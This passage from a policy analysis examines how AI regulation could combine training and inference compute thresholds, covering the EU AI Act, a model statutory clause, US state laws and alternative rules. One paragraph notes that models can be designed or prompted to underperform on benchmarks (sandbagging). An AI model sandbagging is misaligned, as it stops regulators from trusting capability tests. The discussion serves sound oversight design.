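| Secure enclaves, protected hardware that can prove which model and code it ran | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years |
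| A hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires research, about 5 to 10 years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing the model or request | Requires research, about 5 to 10 years |
| Power measurements for each request | Speculative |

"Currently deployable" means at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Besides reasoning tokens, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all report cached tokens. These records would supply most of the numbers in the agent example, but not the active parameters or the list of calls that belong to one task.

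The rating doesn't mean that a regulator could trust the records. Enclaves would help, and Nvidia already sells chips that support them, but none of the four companies offers them through its ordinary model API. Zero-knowledge proofs work for small models, but for the largest ones they add orders of magnitude too much computation to be commercially practical. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate, and none adequate, against a government that runs models on its own machines. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. A second rater who checked seven mechanisms agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

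Closer checks would also reduce users' privacy somewhat. A regulator can audit a yearly total without seeing anyone's requests, but to find the largest task it has to work out which calls belong together. That could require customers' identities, the times of their requests and perhaps the contents. Ansari compares monitoring at this level to communications surveillance and thinks it is unclear whether privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR would allow it. Enclaves could in principle verify the computation while keeping the requests private, but there is no legal framework yet for requiring providers to use them that way.

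## How could a combined formula be written into law?

In the European Union, a combined formula would probably need new legislation to have the same legal effect as the present threshold, although the Commission alone may be able to introduce a weaker version. California and New York would have to amend their statutes. South Korea's government can change its threshold by decree, but the statute behind the decree refers only to training compute.

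### What the European Commission can change

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities based on the computation used to train it. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts "to amend the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" and to supplement benchmarks and indicators when the state of the art makes this necessary. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes under a power given to it by the European Parliament and the Council. It is unclear whether amending a threshold includes changing what it measures.

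On a narrow reading of the EU AI Act, the Commission could replace 10^25 with another number, but that number would still have to be an amount of training computation. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 111* supports this reading because it limits the count to activities that enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". The criteria for designating individual models, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, also refer to computation used for training. The EU's founding treaties support the narrow reading too, since they let the Commission amend only the non-essential elements of a law. A company that came under the act only because of its customers' inference could argue that the choice between regulating training and regulating use is essential.

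The broad reading starts from the word "thresholds" in Article 51(3), which refers to the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2. Paragraph 1 contains no number. It covers models with high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable tools, indicators and benchmarks, so "threshold" seems to mean more than a quantity of FLOP. According to the recital, thresholds should be strong predictors of capability and risk, and could take into account how many users a model may affect. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, also takes a fairly broad view, saying that a delegated act could adjust the value or introduce additional thresholds.

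Article 51(3) also supports the product formula, because it lists "algorithmic improvements" as a reason for amending the thresholds, and a technique that lets a model benefit from longer reasoning is an algorithmic improvement. The formula adjusts the training figure for what the model can do with more inference, which developers can test before release, and it doesn't count customers' computation. A weighted sum is harder to fit into the wording about training because it counts computation that takes place after deployment, though the recital's reference to the number of users gives it some support.

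The Commission therefore has several routes, with different effects:

| Route | What would change | Effect on a model that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on the threshold, Article 51(3) | The number 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| Delegated act on indicators, Article 51(3) | Training-equivalent compute becomes evidence of capability | The provider must notify the Commission if the evidence shows high-impact capabilities |
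| Delegated act on Annex XIII, Article 52(4) | Benefit from extra inference becomes a criterion for designation | The Commission may designate the model individually |
| New legislation | The quantity that Article 51(2) measures | Presumption of high-impact capabilities |

Adding an indicator is the safest way to use the formula without new legislation, because Article 51(3) expressly allows it. But the provider and the Commission would then have to argue about whether a given result proves high-impact capabilities. The power over Annex XIII is also fairly clear, since the European Commission's *Article 52* lets the Commission specify and update the criteria in that annex. The Commission would then have to designate models one at a time, which is practical for a few surprising models but not for screening all models.

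Parliament and the Council amended many parts of the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the official consolidated text shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52. The European Commission could still change its position. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an imperfect proxy and the most suitable approach "at present". That comment concerns the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but the same weakness affects the threshold for systemic risk.

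### Inference that already counts as training

The EU AI Act already counts some inference compute as training compute. Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and models generate synthetic data by inference. Generating the data can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a developer uses a model with 100 billion parameters to write a trillion tokens of synthetic text, then trains a model with 10 billion parameters on that text. Writing the text takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, while training the smaller model on it takes 6 × 10^22.

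Developers often generate several versions of each example and keep the best. Generating ten versions of each takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating 100 takes 2 × 10^25, which is twice the European threshold even before counting the compute used to train the smaller model. If the developer counted only the versions it kept, the figure would stay at 2 × 10^23.

Erben and colleagues see this as a reason to leave most synthetic data out. The same example might need ten attempts or 100, depending on the developer's quality filter, so there is no standard amount of compute per example. The data also keeps its value after training and can serve many other models, much like a dataset written by people. An auditor who finds synthetic text in a dataset may be unable to tell which model wrote it. The well-known UltraFeedback dataset contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed, whose developers have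 not disclosed their compute.

Erben and colleagues would count only computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They apply this rule to Tülu 405B, an open model that the research institute AllenAI trained to prefer useful answers over less useful ones. Other models wrote and graded many of the answers, and Erben and colleagues would exclude that work because its results are reusable. They would include the calculations in which an earlier version of the model assigned probabilities to each answer, because those numbers are useless for training any other model. By their figures, this inference took about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the roughly 4 × 10^25 that went into the model as a whole.

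They acknowledge that their proposal conflicts with the recital. Their objections are also much stronger for data that a developer buys or downloads than for data it generates itself. In the example above, the developer has records of its own chip use and can easily report all 100 versions.

As in the AlphaGo Zero example, the present European rule counts inference that a developer runs for training but not the same inference run by a customer. It offers no precedent for an exchange rate between inference and training compute, because it adds the two one for one. That makes sense for generating training data, where the compute goes into a lasting product, but the compute for a single answer to a customer would add almost nothing to the total.

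### The American states and South Korea

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It therefore covers inference during reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether it covers inference used to generate synthetic data. It doesn't cover inference by the finished model, and no state agency can add it.

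The state's Department of Technology must review the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. In its review, the department must consider how early developers can find out whether the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A combined formula does worse than a training threshold on all three. The department could still recommend one if it found that training compute alone was missing dangerous models.

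California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the state's Government Operations Agency set the threshold from January 2027, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. President Biden's executive order similarly told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting within 90 days, and the order's own threshold applied only until the Secretary did so. An agency with that power could have adopted a combined formula without new legislation.

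New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition, so changing it would take legislation there too. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, even if they had used much less training compute themselves. Lawmakers have therefore already considered a rule for models that are more capable than their own training compute suggests.

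South Korea's AI Basic Act applies its safety duties to AI systems whose cumulative training computation reaches a level set by presidential decree, so the government can revise the number fairly quickly. Because the statute specifies computation used for training, a decree that added deployment compute would face the same objection as the broad reading in Europe. The decree's other criteria are slightly more flexible, because the government could consider a model's use of inference when deciding what counts as state-of-the-art technology.

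Congress could pre-empt the state laws. The federal bill modeled on them was still a discussion draft in June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Ansari describes the United Kingdom's emerging rules for frontier models as non-statutory and says they don't address inference.

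### A model clause

The following clause illustrates how the AI Act could include Pistillo and Villalobos's conversion rule, which they do not put into statutory language. The clause is written for adoption by Parliament and the Council, which avoids the dispute over the Commission's powers.

1. "Task budget" means all the tokens that a model, and any models working with it, generate or read for the first time in order to complete one task, including discarded attempts.
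2. Before placing a model on the market, or using it for anything other than research and testing, the provider shall test it at 1, 10 and 100 times the reference budget for each class of task in the Annex.
3. The "counted budget" is the largest of these budgets at which the model scores at least 5 percentage points higher than at the next smaller one. If there is none, it is the reference budget. If the provider does not carry out the tests, it is 100 times the reference budget.
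4. The Commission shall presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute, multiplied by the figure in the Annex for its counted budget, exceeds 10^25 FLOP in any class.
5. Paragraphs 2 to 4 do not apply to models trained with 10^24 FLOP or less.
6. The provider shall notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the condition in paragraph 4. It shall repeat the tests after any change that is likely to raise the counted budget.
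7. The provider may rebut the presumption by showing that the model, at its counted budget, is clearly less capable than the most advanced models.
8. A customer's choice of task budget does not change a model's classification or make the customer its provider.
9. The Commission shall review the Annex every year and may amend it by delegated act. New figures apply to models released at least six months after the act enters into force.

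The Annex would contain a table like this one, with test instructions for each class:

| Class of task | Reference budget | Exchange rate | Multiplier at 10 times | Multiplier at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answers are hard to check | 1,000 tokens | 1.4 | 5.2 | 10 |
| Mathematics and programming with automatic checks | 5,000 tokens | 2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Agent tasks that take a skilled person about an hour | 1 million tokens | 2 | 3.2 | 10 |

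The multipliers come from the product formula and are capped at 10. The multiplier is 1 at the reference budget. Without the cap, the multiplier in the first row, for 100 times the reference budget, would be about 27.

A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP might improve its scores at 10 times the reference budget but not at 100 times. If it improves on questions that are hard to check, its training-equivalent compute is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption applies. If it improves only in mathematics and programming, its training-equivalent compute is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption does not apply.

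### Reasons for the main choices

The clause counts tokens because providers already record them, and a ratio of tokens can be calculated without knowing how many FLOP the model uses per token. This ratio slightly understates the compute used for long answers from models like DeepSeek-R1. The reference budgets are fixed so that a provider can't avoid the rule by making long answers a reasoning model's default. The figures of 1,000, 5,000 and 1 million tokens are rough starting points that a regulator would need to replace with measurements.

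The exchange rates are also provisional. The first is the working figure from earlier, and the second is the 2023 estimate for tasks whose answers are easy to check. Some experiments found lower rates in mathematics and programming, which would give larger multipliers and put more models over the threshold. There is no good figure for agents, because tests so far have measured how much extra inference improves performance but not how much training would produce the same improvement. A rate of 2 is cautious because it gives relatively little weight to inference.

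Testing is meant to filter out models that use many tokens to little effect. McFadyen and colleagues' results imply that a minimum gain of 5 points per order of magnitude would count extra inference on FrontierMath but not on HealthBench. A smaller minimum would need very large tests. With 1,000 questions and scores around 50%, the difference between two separate scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 5-point gain is unlikely to be luck. With 200 questions, it would be 5 points. The tests must also be hard enough that the model doesn't start near 100%.

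Each test should score only the answer the system finally selects, so that the result doesn't depend on a perfect checker. For programming tasks, the system can include automatic tests, because real users have those too.

The tests would take little compute. Asking a model with 100 billion parameters 1,000 questions, each at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, uses 111 million tokens, or about 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP. One A100 could do that in about 20 hours at its rated speed. That is roughly one 45,000th of the compute used to train even the smallest model covered. Agent tasks take more compute. Running 50 tasks, each at 1, 10 and 100 million tokens, would take about 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of that training compute, and 50 tasks are too few to detect a gain of 5 points reliably.

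Cheating is a bigger concern than cost. Erben and colleagues warn that developers can design or prompt models to underperform on benchmarks (sandbagging), and that the model a regulator tests may differ from the one customers use. Under this clause, a provider would want its model to do well at the reference budget and no better at larger ones. The regulator would therefore need to repeat some tests itself and keep part of the question set secret. The default in paragraph 3 at least removes any benefit from skipping the tests.

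If the multiplier is capped at 10, a model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP can't reach the threshold of 10^25, so the floor follows from the cap. Stating the floor separately makes it clear to small developers that they don't need to run the tests. The floor is ten times the level at which the European Commission normally treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose. If extra inference made a smaller model dangerous, for example in hacking, the Commission would have to designate it individually.

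### When the duty begins

Under the AI Act, developers are expected to know before a model is finished whether the training threshold will apply, because of "the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to a recital quoted by Pinsent Masons. Under the combined clause, a developer would learn the counted budget only from tests. A developer planning to use more than 10^25 FLOP for training could still notify the Commission before it starts. One planning to use between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP would have to wait for the test results or assume the highest multiplier.

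Erben and colleagues propose a notice before training, a fuller one when training is complete, and another when the model is final. The later notices could include the test results. The regulator would have less warning about models that cross the threshold because of inference, but it would receive the results before those models reached the market.

The clause also applies before a company uses a model internally for ordinary work. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and a company with many chips can give its own staff very large task budgets. It is less clear how far the AI Act already covers internal use. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Ansari cites an analysis that finds the act does apply to AI systems deployed internally, with narrow exceptions,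 but he considers the duties undeveloped for inference. A clause that expressly covers internal use would remove this uncertainty.

### Rebutting the presumption

Article 52 already lets a provider argue that, in an exceptional case, its model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are not convincing enough, the Commission must reject them, and the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the guidelines require the provider to base its case on the model's capabilities.

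Rebuttals would have to be more routine under a combined formula, because the formula can misjudge a model by a wide margin. A provider whose model crosses the threshold only because of the multiplier should be able to respond with a direct comparison. It could test the model, at its counted budget, against a few recent models that the Commission has already classified, using tests the Commission chooses. This is more demanding than reporting a FLOP count, but the provider would already have done much of the testing.

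The Commission should also be able to designate a model whose test result falls just below the threshold if the model later proves to be highly capable. Article 52 allows this when the Commission learns of systemic risks that the provider has not reported.

### Where to fix the exchange rate

Lawmakers could put one rate in the statute, publish a table of rates by class of task, or let an agency set the rate. The rate chosen can determine whether the law covers a model. For example, with a counted budget of 10 times the reference, the model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP is above the threshold at a rate of 1.4 and below it at a rate of 2.

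| Method | Legal certainty | Delegation of power | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate in the statute | High, although the rate will be wrong for many tasks | None | New legislation, usually over a year |
| Published table that the Commission amends | Fairly high if changes come with notice | Limited, with a veto for Parliament and the Council | About three to six months after the Commission adopts the act |
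| Rate set by an agency | Low unless the agency publishes its method and timetable | Broad, and easier to challenge in court | Possibly a few weeks |

A single statutory rate is the easiest to apply, because every developer could do the calculation, and the easiest to defend in court, because lawmakers would have chosen it themselves. But the evidence doesn't support one rate for all tasks, and legislation is slow. Even the Digital Omnibus, which the EU treated as urgent, took almost eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to its adoption. A reference budget could be out of date by the time the law setting it was adopted.

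An agency could react much faster than a legislature. In the EU, the obvious candidate is the European Commission's AI Office, which could put a rate in guidelines. But the Commission states that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, so a provider could accept the statute and contest the rate. An American legislature could give an agency power to make binding rules, as SB 1047 would have done, though a court might ask whether the legislature had given the agency enough guidance. Telling the agency to choose a rate that "reflects the evidence" would leave it free to include or exclude dozens of models.

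The model clause uses the published table because it divides the work sensibly between legislators and the Commission. Parliament and the Council would set the 10^25 threshold, the floor, the budgets to test and the basic calculation. The Commission could revise the reference budgets and multipliers, but the statute should cap the multiplier at 10 so that a delegated act couldn't extend the law to far smaller models. Every model has to be tested in all classes, so developers and regulators wouldn't need to argue about which class a general-purpose model belongs to.

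A procedure for such amendments already exists. Under *Article 97*, the European Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If both confirm earlier that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes it. This timetable makes annual reviews realistic, but the twice-yearly reviews that Erben and colleagues recommend for training thresholds would leave little time between amendments.

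Frequent changes can also disrupt developers' planning. Erben and colleagues describe a company that plans a model around a training technique outside the current definition. If the definition changes before release, the company has to reconsider whether the model still suits its purpose. The six-month delay in paragraph 9 reduces this problem. It also means that a model released under the old table keeps its classification when the table changes, even if a new model with the same results would get a different one. If the older model turned out to be dangerous, the Commission could designate it.

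### When a customer raises the budget

Suppose a customer takes a model that its provider has tested up to 100,000 tokens and generates 1,000 drafts of 1,000 tokens each. The task budget is a million tokens, ten times the largest test. Under paragraph 8, the model's classification stays the same and the customer has no duty to notify anyone. The provider is responsible for testing the model honestly and reporting the result, but not for each customer's settings.

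The clause doesn't require developers to report downstream inference, which answers the objection that they can't control it. A provider also gains nothing by releasing a model with a low token limit and raising it later, because the tests go up to 100 times the reference budget regardless of the initial customer limit. The same rules apply to open-weight models.

Besides buying extra tokens, a customer might build an agent around the model or add a checker that makes a thousand drafts far more useful than they were in the provider's tests. The AI Act's existing approach to modified models would rarely cover such a customer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and building an agent or a checker may take no training compute.

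Making every such company a provider would be excessive, because thousands of businesses build agents from other companies' models. Ansari cites Williams and colleagues' argument that voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers should come before direct regulation of downstream developers. The Commission could instead add important new checkers and agent designs to the official tests at each annual review. Providers would then have to use these when testing new models. For a model already on the market, the Commission could run the tests itself and designate the model if the results were serious enough.

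The clause only decides who has to classify a model. A customer who uses a million tokens to plan a cyberattack would still be responsible for the attack under ordinary criminal and civil law. The provider could also be liable if it hid test results or ignored a duty that came with the classification. If the provider had tested the model properly and the model was below the threshold, the AI Act's systemic-risk duties would not apply to the provider, however many tokens the customer used.

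## Would a simpler rule do the same job?

A lower training threshold would do nearly the same job as the model clause and require far less testing. It would cover every model the clause could cover, plus an unknown number that gain little from extra inference. Three other rules also avoid the need for a precise exchange rate between training and inference compute: a two-tier threshold, capability tests at large inference budgets, and duties that depend on the developer's size.

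We can compare the rules by applying them to a hypothetical reasoning model with 50 billion parameters. Its developer spends $200 million a year on AI research and used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 10^23 for reinforcement learning, or 1.2 × 10^24 in total. On questions whose answers are hard to check, the model's scores keep rising until it uses 100,000 tokens, 100 times the reference budget.

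The last column of the table gives the result for the same model before reinforcement learning, assuming that longer answers would not yet improve it.

| Rule | Trigger | Reasoning model | Before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| European threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP of training | Not covered | Not covered |
| Model clause | Training-equivalent compute above 10^25 FLOP | Covered, at 1.2 × 10^25 | Not covered |
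| Two-tier test | 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, or 10^24 for models trained to use long inference | Covered | Not covered |
| Lower threshold | More than 10^24 FLOP of training | Covered | Covered |
| Tests at the largest budget | A dangerous level of ability | Depends on its scores | Depends on its scores |
| Developer rule | More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Not covered | Not covered |

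### A lower line for reasoning models

Ord suggests covering all models pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and models above a lower pretraining threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers have trained them further for high-inference use. A regulator would need to know the pretraining figure and whether the model had this further training, both of which the developer knows before release. It would not have to measure token budgets or choose an exchange rate between training and inference compute.

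Good evidence supports treating reasoning training as a special case. In a 2025 essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1 at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest level of MATH, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o using less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Some of the improvement came from o1's longer answers, but a threshold on total training compute would capture almost none of the improvement.

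The two-tier test still implicitly converts reasoning training and later inference into pretraining compute. Its lower threshold is a hundredth of the upper one, so it counts them as worth up to two orders of magnitude of pretraining. At an exchange rate of 1.4, inference alone would have to increase about 630-fold to make up that difference. Reasoning training makes up part of it, but a gap of 100 still depends on the assumption that someone will use the model heavily.

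Ord worries that a second tier would add complexity and make the thresholds less clear, when their clarity is what makes them effective now. The difficulty is deciding which models a developer has trained for long inference. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of V3 showed that a customer could cheaply turn an ordinary open model into a reasoning model, and the law would have to specify who is then responsible for it. Repeated sampling needs no reasoning training, so a developer could sell a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP without that training, stay outside both tiers, and leave customers to generate thousands of attempts.

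The distinction may also stop separating models. If developers give nearly every new model some reasoning training, the lower threshold will apply to nearly all of them and the upper one will hardly matter.

### A lower threshold with a margin

Heim and Koessler proposed that regulators could add a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude to allow for later improvements to a finished model. They expected such improvements to be gradual and unlikely to let a model catch up with others that had orders of magnitude more pretraining. Their buffer would lower the European threshold to 10^24 FLOP.

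Lawmakers would also end up with a flat threshold if they removed the model clause's tests and kept its floor. Developers would then know before training whether the law applied.

Setting the margin still requires a rough estimate of how far inference compute can replace training compute. A margin large enough to cover Pistillo and Villalobos's conversions would put the European threshold at 10^23 FLOP for most tasks, and even lower for mathematics and coding.

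*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes very cautious thresholds. The paper, from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress toward AI that is much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also prohibit training an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

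These numbers are low even among proposals for international agreements. The other three proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that specify a limit would prohibit training only above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for their caution. Nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Better algorithms and data will also make future models trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable than today's, which is why the agreement would also restrict some AI research. They point out that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, at about 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, are only slightly above the limit.

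The agreement would prohibit the hypothetical model because its total exceeds 10^24 FLOP. The limit on further training would also have stopped the first phase of R1's reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI puts at 6 × 10^23 FLOP. But it would allow DeepSeek's fine-tuning on sample answers, which took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Someone with an existing model could still get much of the benefit of reasoning training this way, unless the restrictions on research prevented them from doing so.

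The thresholds don't limit how long a permitted model can reason. The agreement would ban clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored buildings. Even 16 of the older A100s, at their rated speed, could run 1,000 reasoning chains of 100,000 tokens each on a model with 100 billion parameters in a little over an hour.

Ruiloba Portilla, who tested these thresholds during a MIRI fellowship, concludes that they remain workable but should allow for the jump in ability that inference can bring. He doesn't say how large that allowance should be. If the coalition wanted no model to perform better than an ordinary one trained with 10^25 FLOP, the limit would have to be about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming an exchange rate of 1.4 and up to 100 times the reference inference. That is a little over a third of the proposed limit.

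The main weakness of a lower threshold is that it covers too many models. On the estimates for the end of 2026, moving the European line from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would raise the number of models covered from about 70 to about 200, and bring in perhaps 50 developers who now have no model above the line. The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of Europe's Code of Practice say in an accompanying statement that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They already want the European Commission to narrow the group covered by the present threshold.

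A treaty meant to prevent human extinction can accept this drawback more easily than a law about documentation and testing. Heim and Koessler also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. That would limit the number of companies covered, but it could miss the models at issue here. If xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, as Ord reports, and a similar amount on pretraining, the threshold would now be 2 × 10^25 FLOP or higher, well above the hypothetical model.

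### Tests at the largest budget

Caparelli Piochi would test models for dangerous capabilities at the largest inference budget they will have in use, because a test at one fixed budget becomes outdated as soon as someone gives the model more. His example is a hacking agent built on a model below the training threshold. Alone, at an ordinary budget, the model scores below the danger level. But with tools for running code and searching the web, it can look up newly disclosed software flaws and try one attack after another. Ord also suggests thresholds based on capability, provided that the tests assume a large inference budget.

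The classification then depends on both the score and where testing stops. Suppose the law applies to any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and the hypothetical model completes 30% with 1 million tokens per task, 45% with 10 million and 60% with 100 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would conclude that the law doesn't apply to it. Caparelli Piochi would have providers declare a limit on each call, but that limit doesn't determine where testing should stop.

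The European Code requires part of this. Its Appendix 3.2 requires developers to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, for example by "adapting test-time compute". At a minimum, developers must match what relevant malicious users could get from the model and how they expect customers to use it. The Code does not specify a maximum budget or a number of tokens. For hacking, though, matching malicious users arguably requires a large token budget, since AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average.

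Other parts of the Code require developers to update their risk report if a later increase in inference compute materially changes what a model can do. If the developer makes that change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before customers get the new version. These rules largely close the loophole of releasing a model with a low inference limit and raising it afterwards.

It is less clear how far developers go in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the appendix. It records flexible token limits in hacking tests. For some questions about weapons of mass destruction, it records results that count the best of five attempts, which use only 0.7 OOM more inference than a single attempt.

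The chapter applies only to models that the AI Act already classes as a systemic risk, so the hypothetical model, with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, would not have to undergo the tests that might show it to be dangerous unless the Commission designated it. The Code is also voluntary. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Meta, which release open models that customers can run with as much inference as they like.

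Extending the tests to every smaller model would be expensive. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most risks and test methods, and every developer must examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The model clause requires much simpler tests, which only have to show whether more tokens raise a score.

Heim and Koessler's main objection to a capability threshold is that developers can run the tests only during or after training, and forecasts of the results are unreliable. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the model's answers, and a company can choose favorable tests or make its model underperform. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would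 discourage developers from looking for them.

These objections are weaker when another rule decides who must test. Ansari favors using training compute as a first screen, as do Heim and Koessler. With a training compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the developer of the hypothetical model would know in advance that it had to run the tests, and couldn't avoid the duty by skipping them.

### Rules that attach to the developer

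Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They suggest lawmakers could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a training threshold. Ord notes that California's law already combines compute with revenue.

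They argue that many risks come from a company's practices, such as poor protection of trade secrets or weak checks on staff, and that a company's size changes more slowly than its technology. A training threshold also exempts small reasoning models. They think OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, although o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and programming. A rule based on the developer would cover both. It would also avoid disputes about whether a new fine-tune or a higher token limit creates a new model, because the company would report on everything it runs.

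The hypothetical model's developer spends a fifth of the $1 billion, so the rule would exempt it. If Google had trained an identical model, the rule would apply. A company might also try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They worry more that dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the most advanced ones. They admit they have no very good answer to this problem, which a combined formula is meant to address.

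A limit on a developer's total compute behaves like the weighted sum with a weight of 1. Suppose the hypothetical developer used as much compute on experiments and other research as on the model itself, for a total of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model then generates 10 million answers of 10,000 tokens a day, a year of use adds about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to about 6 × 10^24. One customer who runs 1,000 chains of 100,000 tokens on a single problem adds less than two parts in a million to that total.

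Such a total measures the company's size and is a poor guide to what its model can do on a hard task. Its one practical advantage over both the sum for a single model and the product formula is that nobody has to decide whether a calculation was training, synthetic data generation or customer use, since all of it counts.

### Faults that all the compute rules share

Epoch AI's essay makes three criticisms of training thresholds, and a combined formula would address only part of one. The first is that equal amounts of compute can improve a model by very different amounts, as comparing GPT-4o and o1 shows. The two-tier test roughly accounts for this, but the formula doesn't because it starts by adding pretraining and reinforcement learning compute together.

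The usual totals also leave out the compute used to train the larger models that smaller ones learn to imitate, and the separate reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. DistilBERT, an early language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. A lower threshold would still miss a good imitation of a large model if training the imitation took little compute. A total across all of a developer's models would include the larger model and the reward models, but only if the same company had trained them.

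The last criticism is that a model's abilities after training depend on its tools and the software around it, as well as its inference budget. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's models much better at programming, without more training, by letting them use external tools. The combined formula counts the inference budget but not the tools, unless the official tests include them. Capability tests handle all three problems best because they measure the finished system.

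Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI values compute because developers can plan it and auditors can check it. It also expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in models that use the most compute. It doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon compute, but it suggests researching better measures, adding capability tests, and regulating particular applications or whole organizations.

### What the formula would still add

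The best argument for the formula is that it gives a graded result, while the two-tier test can put models in the wrong order. Ord's test would exempt an ordinary model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and no reasoning training, but cover the hypothetical reasoning model, which has about an eightieth as much pretraining. Without a cap, the product formula gives the reasoning model a value of about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP even with 100 times the reference inference, so the exempt model is probably more capable.

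A graded rule also gives developers less reason to keep training compute just below a threshold. If the hypothetical model's developer cut training to 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the model would avoid both the two-tier test and a flat threshold of 10^24, but the uncapped formula would still put it at 2.7 × 10^25. However, the model clause has a floor at 10^24, so the smaller version would avoid it just as easily. Removing the floor and the cap would close that gap, but it would mean testing hundreds of small models.

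The formula's result is also partly predictable. Since the clause multiplies training compute by between 1 and 10, the hypothetical developer knows before training that the result will be between 1.2 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer couldn't learn that much in advance from a capability test, but the range includes the threshold, so it still can't tell whether the law will apply. With a flat threshold of 10^24 FLOP, it would have known immediately whether the law applied.

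The clause's only advantage over that flat line is that it could exempt some of the roughly 130 models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has measured how many of them gain too little from extra inference to reach the clause's threshold. If the law requires only a notice and a few published test results, covering all 130 adds little burden, and the flat line is the better choice. If it imposes duties as demanding as the European Code's, sorting the models first could be worthwhile.
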